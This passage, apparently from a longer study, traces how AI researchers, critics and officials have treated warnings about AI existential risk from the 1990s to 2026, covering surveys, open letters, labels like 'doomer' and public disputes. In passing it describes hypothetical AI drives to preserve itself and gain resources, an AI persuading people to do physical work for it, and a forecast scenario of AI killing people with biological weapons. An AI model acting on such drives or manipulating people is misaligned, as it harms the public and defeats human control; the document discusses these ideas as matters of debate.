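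### Nilsson's complaint and a separate name

Researchers' caution about making promises may have led them to set less ambitious goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted a complaint by Nilsson, in a passage that Ciro Santilli reproduces on a personal website. Nilsson thought that concern for "respectability" had had a "stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. He had heard them argue that AI had now made solid progress and should not risk its reputation. He believed this had led to more work on "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought, and less on "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence. Bostrom added that other senior figures, including Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston, had expressed similar views.

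Nilsson was reporting what he had heard from colleagues, without names or numbers. All four men were eminent enough to complain safely, as the stigma explanation would predict. But Nilsson's other writings support the rival explanations too. In 1995 he wrote that the field had turned to specialised programs partly because building general systems was "very hard". In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) recalled that when he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors asked, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" A researcher who kept hearing that question might switch to narrow tools even without fearing ridicule. The complaint was also about lost ambition, and nothing in it suggests that researchers were hiding worries about danger.

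In the same history, Nilsson predicted that human-level AI would arrive, probably this century. He discussed the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems would have drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and thought it raised "valid concerns". He also observed that the idea of a singularity, a point when technological progress becomes unimaginably rapid, had "provoked much derision". So a respected scientist could discuss these ideas in a university press book, at least at the end of a long career.

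Some researchers who still wanted to build general intelligence gave their work a separate name. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel considered too controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gave this account in a later recollection quoted on the blog New Savanna. He dates the book to 2005, although the publisher's date is 2007. By the time Nilsson finished his history, an institute that Goertzel chaired was holding AGI conferences and using the term to distinguish its aims from "the bulk of mainstream" AI. Nilsson still wrote of "human-level AI".

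Supporters of general AI therefore helped to draw this boundary. Calling their work "real AI" would have implied that most AI researchers were not really doing AI, which is the rhetoric of expulsion. They used "AGI" instead, which left the old name to the majority and described a smaller field. The new term gave scattered researchers a community, but it probably also made their goal easier to dismiss, because critics could now reject AGI without rejecting AI.

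Other critics attacked the goal under its older name, artificial intelligence. In 2006 *Skeptic*, a magazine best known for debunking pseudoscience, published *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article by the computer scientist Peter Kassan on "the futile quest for artificial intelligence". Kassan gave reasons why the problem was harder than anyone had expected. Publishing the article there associated human-level AI with pseudoscience, but readers could still assess his reasons.

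### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 the president of AAAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, and to consider whether guidelines for research or policies to constrain autonomous systems would be useful. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and David Waltz, who made one of the three forecasts mentioned above. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

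Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" or a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and focusing on shorter-term problems, including protecting privacy, making systems able to explain their reasoning, and dealing with criminals or hostile governments that use AI.

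This was monopolization, because the panel claimed for AI researchers the authority to say which futures were plausible. Horvitz and Selman cited Ray Kurzweil, popular novels and films as examples of the radical views. Yet Good had described the intelligence explosion fifty years earlier, and Minsky had said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Attributing such ideas to futurists and novelists treated part of the field's own history as if it came from outside the field. The advice to reassure the public may also have served to protect researchers' autonomy, since a frightened public might demand restrictions, but Horvitz and Selman did not give this as a motive.

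The report said little about why the experts felt comfortable. The closest it came to a reason was that AI scientists themselves found progress "somewhat disappointing" compared with earlier hopes. Some panel members still wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and estimate its likelihood, and the subgroup favoured work on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. This does not fit Price's reputation trap, in which a field avoids studying a disreputable idea.

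Sincere disbelief explains most of this. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist", but that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had since changed their minds. He gave technical reasons, above all that machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. He also mentioned deep learning, whose success had surprised the many researchers who had moved away from neural networks. If he was right, new evidence changed what people believed. But famous outsiders began warning about AI at about the same time, which would also have made the subject easier to raise, so we can't tell from the timing whether researchers were persuaded or the subject had lost some of its stigma.

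### The warnings of 2014 and the replies

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI could threaten humanity, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Many critics replied that AI this capable was very far away, but not all the warnings depended on its being near. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, was written by two people who expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades of work, as with climate change.

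Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) began by noting that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, who had expressed concern, were not AI researchers, and then turned to people who were. One of them, Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", whereas a very capable system need not have goals of its own. The World Economic Forum article had already addressed a similar point. Its writers did not expect an AI to "wake up" and want to kill people, but feared that humanity's destruction would be a side effect of something else. Credentials cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which was about whether a system that pursues goals set by people could be dangerous.

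The Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with its own list of AI researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or a near-term singularity. It included only professors at good universities with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. The list showed that concern was not confined to outsiders. Its criteria also followed the opponents' rule that AI credentials determine who deserves a hearing, although the post's author doubted that the dispute was really between two camps of luminaries.

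Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, replied in 2015 by comparing worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that nobody can usefully work on a problem so remote and ill-defined, and it makes anyone who does work on it look silly. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptics' arguments by two critics of them, quotes a reply to the comparison. According to that reply, nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. A closer parallel would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. This counters the charge of remoteness, but a sceptic can still say that research done decades early may be wasted. Ng had a commercial interest in AI's reputation, but he had also sat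 on the 2009 panel, so his scepticism may have been sincere and long-held.

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, took a milder tone in January 2015. Many AI researchers signed it, as did Hawking and Musk. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, although an accompanying list of research priorities discussed a possible intelligence explosion. This was expansion in Gieryn's sense, because the signatories presented safety as a technical problem that AI researchers should take on, without attacking anyone's standing to do so.

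The mild wording could be self-censorship, if signatories feared more than they were willing to say publicly. It could equally be what people with different opinions could agree on. Selman's slides, which are on the institute's website, fit the second reading better. He wrote that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but that there was "no consensus on what should be done". He thought researchers could more easily agree to build safeguards into AI systems than to restrict the technology, and he promoted the "many interesting research opportunities" this would create.

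### The AI100 report and Etzioni's poll

In 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project based at Stanford University, made a more sceptical statement. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project's origins to the AAAI panel. The 2016 report said that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was surprised that AI researchers themselves were now calling such AI impossible.

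The AI100 sentence goes further than the 2009 panel, which had called radical outcomes unlikely. Its mention of movies encourages readers to treat the subject as fiction, though it might also be a fair correction of what the public had learned from films. The phrase "race of superhuman robots" is vague and could mean something much narrower than superintelligence. Separating AI from Hollywood serves monopolization, and perhaps autonomy, but the sentence contains no argument that such machines are impossible.

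In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Oren Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for sustained contributions to AI. The survey, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) answered.

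| Option | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows and concluded that, for 92.5% of those who answered, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of the Fellows' comments, which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes. One Fellow argued that single-purpose programs sometimes excel but that "the world is not neatly compartmentalized into single-problem questions". Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI. Unlike the first comment, which addresses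 whether superintelligence is near, the second is about Bostrom's character and the institute he ran, and it is the clearest attempt at expulsion in the exchange.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that the poll was only about a date, not about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", and the article counted his answer as evidence against his own view. By the same method, they wrote, the headline could have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, which is the total for the first three rows. Bostrom also thought AI researchers gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell asked whether anyone would ignore climate change because its worst effects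 were more than 25 years away.

They also rejected Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They pointed out that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not overlooking cheap electricity. As an example of experts badly underestimating progress, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One example does not show that experts usually underestimate progress, and Simon and Minsky had overestimated it.

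On the question of danger, Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. The survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, set out to clarify expert opinion on a subject that some people ignored or considered science fiction. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents from a group of 100 highly cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That threshold combines two different outcomes, so someone who gave a 14% chance of a moderately bad result and a 1% chance of catastrophe would have met it.

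Etzioni apologised for printing the Trump comparison and said that he had also apologised to Bostrom. He maintained that scientists should assess the risk using data and that his article offered some. The article's data were about timing and cannot show how worried the Fellows were. The Fellows answered anonymously, so fear of ridicule is an unlikely reason for their late dates, and the poll is good evidence that most respondents sincerely did not expect superintelligence soon. The last dated option was very wide, grouping people who expected superintelligence in 30 years with people who expected it in 500. According to Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, many respondents would have chosen several centuries. If the AI100 report's "probably" not "even possible" referred to superintelligence, it was a minority opinion among respondents, since only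 a quarter of them chose "never".

Etzioni disagreed with Dafoe and Russell about how early to start preparing for dangerous AI, but readers who saw only the headlines "No, the Experts Don't" and "Yes, We Are Worried" would have thought that they disagreed about whether the danger was real. Etzioni told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, and that he objected to treating it as urgent. He also had evidence that AI was still weak. When his institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60%. Dafoe and Russell did not claim that superintelligence was imminent.

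### Were outsiders a fair target?

Critics had good reason to question the celebrities' authority. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced how prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs presented AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Galanos called them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. After following their statements from the press into government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US, Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommended including AI experts in policymaking and investigating the origins and purposes of the new institutes that study future risks.

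Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special insight into machine learning, and a government would have been wrong to change policy because he was famous. In Gieryn's terms, the celebrities were attempting expansion into a field that belonged to others, and it was reasonable to ask what they knew. Their expertise matters in deciding how much weight to give their word, but it has no bearing on an argument that someone else can check, such as Bostrom's claim that a system with badly chosen goals could do great harm without any malice.

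Expertise in AI is different from expertise in forecasting. Some of the people who best understood the AI programs of the 1960s made some of the worst predictions about them. A new technology's effects on society also depend on law, politics and psychology, and the AAAI panel itself recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

The absence of AI experts from the debate is also hard to interpret. Most may have thought the danger unreal and seen little reason to join, or some may have been worried but kept quiet to protect their reputations, leaving outsiders with no AI careers at risk to speak first. The experts who did take part disagreed, so a government that followed Galanos's advice in 2016 could have invited both Etzioni and Russell and heard opposite views on whether to start preparing.

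## The published record since 2023: warnings, dismissals and labels

### The extinction statement and *Nature*'s reply

By 2023 the warnings no longer came mainly from outside the field. Price notes that in March many leading AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

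In a preface, the Center wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a succinct statement would make this easier. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously. In Kuran's terms, the Center was trying to push people past their tipping points by showing them how many others would be on their side.

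The preface shows that the organisers believed some people were holding back, but it gives no examples. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement's brevity also helped to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. If researchers feared ridicule, they more likely feared it from colleagues, employers or journalists than from the general public. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

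The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel whose 2009 report suggested telling the public how unlikely radical outcomes were, also signed. He could have done so without changing his mind, because the statement gives no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 50%.

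Some critics responded by placing the warnings outside science. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already replied to Hinton that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the harms that AI was already causing. They could hardly call Hinton an outsider, as earlier critics had called Hawking, so they treated his claim, rather than him, as unscientific. That November, the World Economic Forum's *The RenAIssance* (2023) came closer to excluding the people as well, contrasting a "doomer outcry" backed by big names in academia and business with "the voice of real researchers".

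The most prominent reply was an editorial in *Nature* in June 2023, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors gave two main reasons, in paragraphs reproduced by the AI Now Institute. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". This is a description of boundary-work, which the editors also engaged in when they contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks".

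Price replied twice, first with Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) and then alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. In the second, he argued that the editors had the burden of proof the wrong way round. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. Wrongly dismissing a real risk of extinction would be worse still, so anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to take it seriously. Price thought that *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to be so certain. He also objected to the editors' attack on motives, which compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

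Price had a stake in the dispute as a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. *Nature* published a letter from Price and Connelly, so its editors were not refusing to hear the other side. Price's argument works well against anyone who refuses to examine the risk, but it is less decisive about priorities, because a government that wrongly treats extinction as urgent also makes a mistake, one that may harm other people.

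### The critics' case

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers responded to the extinction statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four, who included a vice president at Google, were mainly concerned that work on extinction risk would take time and resources from other problems. They argued that legislatures can pass only so many laws each year and academics cannot study every danger. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids for this reason, even though an asteroid could wipe us out. The four accepted that some research on extinction risk is worthwhile, but denied that the risk belongs in the same class as climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. They also thought the remedies could conflict. Restrictions on releasing AI models openly might help prevent a rogue AI, but they could make the industry less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

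Richards and colleagues thought extinction very unlikely. They argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that AI does none of these things independently. AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and a superintelligent AI would presumably recognise this and preserve us. Before it could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making, and each of these steps, which they called checkpoints, would give people a chance to intervene.

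Checkpoints are useful only if people can agree to stop at them, and in 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately. An AI might also persuade people to do physical work for it. Richards and colleagues considered this possibility and recommended tackling the manipulation and scams that AI already makes easier. This would help with both problems but might not be enough against a far more capable system.

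Other critics focus on who benefits. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in *Scientific American* in 2023, accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They said the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden that summer were toothless. On this view, a company can look responsible by directing attention to a hypothetical future machine, without changing the products it sells now.

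Torben Swoboda and colleagues questioned the causal part of this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have both attracted investors and alarmed people. They also pointed out that many academics and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement without sharing the executives' financial interests.

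In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball made a version of the argument that does not require anyone to be lying. He wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and the myth of genius inventors whose work outsiders cannot understand. He thought the companies had been so successful that they now seemed to believe the myth themselves. If so, an anonymous survey would find sincere fear among their employees, but the industry's culture would still have produced that fear. Ball wanted critics to challenge how the industry frames the question instead of arguing over probabilities. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs some estimate of the probability, however it frames the question.

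A third group of objections concerns the idea of AGI itself. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their case. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that people building it use "the language of 'safety'" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* adds that those who fear AGI and those who want to speed up its development share an underlying worldview.

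Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, in an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society has reprinted. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application against a specification, but nobody can properly test "AGI" for safety because it has no agreed definition. This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics, and people who fear extinction could adopt it, because a powerful system that nobody can test is a reason for alarm. The history may help explain why some people want AGI, but it cannot show whether AGI would be dangerous. Ignoring someone's argument because of that history would discredit them by association, like Goffman's courtesy stigma.

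*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, combines the conceptual objection with the complaint about crowding out. Its subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If AGI is an illusion, a regulator who prepares for it is wasting effort, whatever probabilities are assigned. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* notes that researchers now contest both the scientific standing of claims about AGI and the motives and values behind them.

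Swoboda and colleagues observed in 2025 that sceptics mostly made their case in opinion pieces, interviews, blogs and social media, and that hardly any scholarly publications developed it systematically. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the team presented the gap as a problem and set out to state the sceptics' arguments more carefully. Some scholarly critiques did exist. Gebru and Torres had published in the journal *First Monday*, and the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists made the crowding-out argument.

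Stigma could explain the shortage of sceptical journal articles if scholars thought the topic too silly to write a paper about. But scholars who believe that talk of extinction distracts from real problems also have a good reason not to write more about it. Either way, counting only journal articles would underestimate how many experts are sceptical.

### Testing the crowding-out claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of these narratives on the public. After registering their hypotheses, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read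 nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in a similar tone.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, they should also lower the ratings of those harms. The table shows the effect on those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

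| Rating of immediate harms | Change in earlier study (adjusted p) | Change in Study 3 (adjusted p) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not appear in the third and largest study, which had 4,800 participants. Participants also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction.

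This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. But the participants could raise their ratings of both kinds of harm, whereas legislatures with limited time and foundations with fixed budgets have to choose. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, notes that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An experiment on newspaper readers cannot show where that money would otherwise have gone, whether to research on discrimination or to something unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues' argument was mainly about lawmakers and researchers, so these experiments leave it largely untested.

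### Doomers, accelerationists and the word "safety"

While academics argued over priorities, people online were sorting one another into camps. "Doomer" was already internet slang for someone fatalistic about problems such as overpopulation or peak oil. "Accelerationist", by contrast, was a label some people in the AI debate chose for themselves. Know Your Meme traces "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to a few Twitter users who announced in mid-2022 that they had invented a new philosophy. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has paid much attention to AI risk. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc attracted technologists who had nothing to do with AI because it pushed back against public worries about the technology industry in general.

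In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The investor Marc Andreessen responded by posting "E/acc!", and Fortune (2023) traced a tension between accelerationists and doomers to OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a non-profit board controlled a profit-making company. The dispute about who should run the company had become a contest between two camps. Another insult, "decel", was spreading by then. The Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined it as someone who thinks that AI and other technologies are developing dangerously fast and that people should deliberately slow them down. According to the news article it quoted as an example, "decels" still wanted to build AI, only more carefully.

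On Link and Phelan's definition, a label needs power behind it to become a stigma, and David Sacks had some of that power as the White House's special adviser on AI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that in August 2025 he declared "Doomer narratives were wrong". He gave a checkable reason, that five American companies were competing closely and no single model dominated, and he conceded that this could change. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". This accusation didn't address any argument about AI, and a researcher who hoped for government work might well have wanted to avoid the "doomer" label.

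*Nature*'s editors had suspected that the warnings helped AI companies, while Sacks saw a well-funded campaign against AI. Each could be right about some of the people involved, but neither motive can explain all the warnings.

Governments were also changing their vocabulary, apparently because officials thought "safety" had become an unattractive word. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Earlier international AI summits had focused on safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, as Brookings notes.

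The new names are poor evidence of what the officials believed or what their institutes did. AlgorithmWatch lists the renamed British institute among the backers of the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The British government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who wanted less talk of extinction and more attention to discrimination therefore gained little from the change.

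The labels also leave out people who fit neither camp. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh identified four ways AI ethics and AI safety researchers deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Kasirzadeh, who has tried to close the gap between the two fields, signed the 2023 extinction statement.

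### Company employees speak up

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, though all three had signed the extinction statement in 2023. That statement called reducing the risk of extinction a priority but committed their companies to nothing, while a ban would have stopped their most ambitious work. Commercial incentives could explain why they didn't sign, but they may also have sincerely thought a ban unwise or unworkable.

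In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone.

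John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Center for AI Safety had given a similar reason three years earlier. Some comments published with the statement were much more alarming than its text. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

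Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An employee whose boss has signed takes little risk by signing too, and may feel some pressure to do so. The statement is good evidence that employees could express this degree of worry, but weaker evidence that 1,171 people had been waiting for permission to express it. The companies might also benefit from a coordinated slowdown, because each could slow down without falling behind the others.

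Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, was less restrained when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible company, Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. The post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

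Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the probability of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Anthropic evidently did not stop its staff from discussing the danger in public. Coxon spoke up on leaving, but Hubinger said much the same about extinction while still employed there, and Axios notes that Amodei had already told its reporters there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was behaving recklessly would have been harder to make as an employee.

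Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Many people treated it as either a disastrous public relations mistake or a calculated attempt to market the company through fear. These readings rest on opposite assumptions about what was good for Anthropic. If the post was a mistake, he was probably sincere and had broken a norm of keeping such views quiet, but there was no such norm to break if the company wanted people to hear them as marketing. Neither reading is about whether 10% was a reasonable estimate.

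Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused such alarm. Ball was also dismayed that reporters rarely asked where such beliefs came from and seemed to assume that people who build AI must know best. That criticism is fair when applied to forecasts. But Coxon also reported how colleagues thought and how two companies behaved, which a former employee is well placed to know. Hinton, who no longer worked for a company, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

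In the same week as these exchanges, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. At least at the top of OpenAI, such views no longer disqualified a person from a position of trust.

### Pinker and Alexander on argument and insult

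That autumn, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about AI risk and about whether they were arguing fairly. Alexander, whose old blog *Slate Star Codex* had listed AI researchers worried about superintelligence, was annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter in September, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. He apologised for any offence, denied making personal attacks and said he had mainly offered reasonable arguments that AI might be less dangerous than Alexander feared.

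In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth. He still wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable" and would have liked to read it back to him on stage. He promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and then question his honour.

Pinker argued that people who predict catastrophe treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that he needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He recalled that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and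 that newer models had then overcome the failures sceptics cited. He also pointed to studies in which animals that did well on one mental task tended to do well on others, which suggests that general intelligence is not peculiar to humans.

Alexander's examples are strong evidence against the idea that AI was about to stop improving. They do not show that a more intelligent AI would want to harm people or be able to. Pinker's point about learning through experiment is relevant to how quickly it could do so.

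Pinker (2026) responded in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. He adds that their median dates were later. Placing this passage beside the 2027 date makes the forecast sound about to fail, but the passage dates the killing to mid-2030.

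Pinker regarded any offence as incidental to his arguments, but Alexander thought the way Pinker had argued was itself offensive. Both made points that opponents could answer, along with remarks that mainly lowered the other's standing. According to its subtitle, Pinker's essay explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", a boundary that leaves room for respectable concern on the safety side. Pinker was a famous professor and Alexander had his own large readership, so neither had much to lose, and their freedom to insult each other is little evidence of what a doctoral student could safely say.

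### Permission to speak and private belief

The best evidence in these documents that people had hidden their views comes from coverage of the 2023 extinction statement. According to HOLO, the *New York Times* called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. If so, their earlier public statements had understated their concerns. But these executives may have kept quiet to protect their companies rather than because they feared looking foolish.

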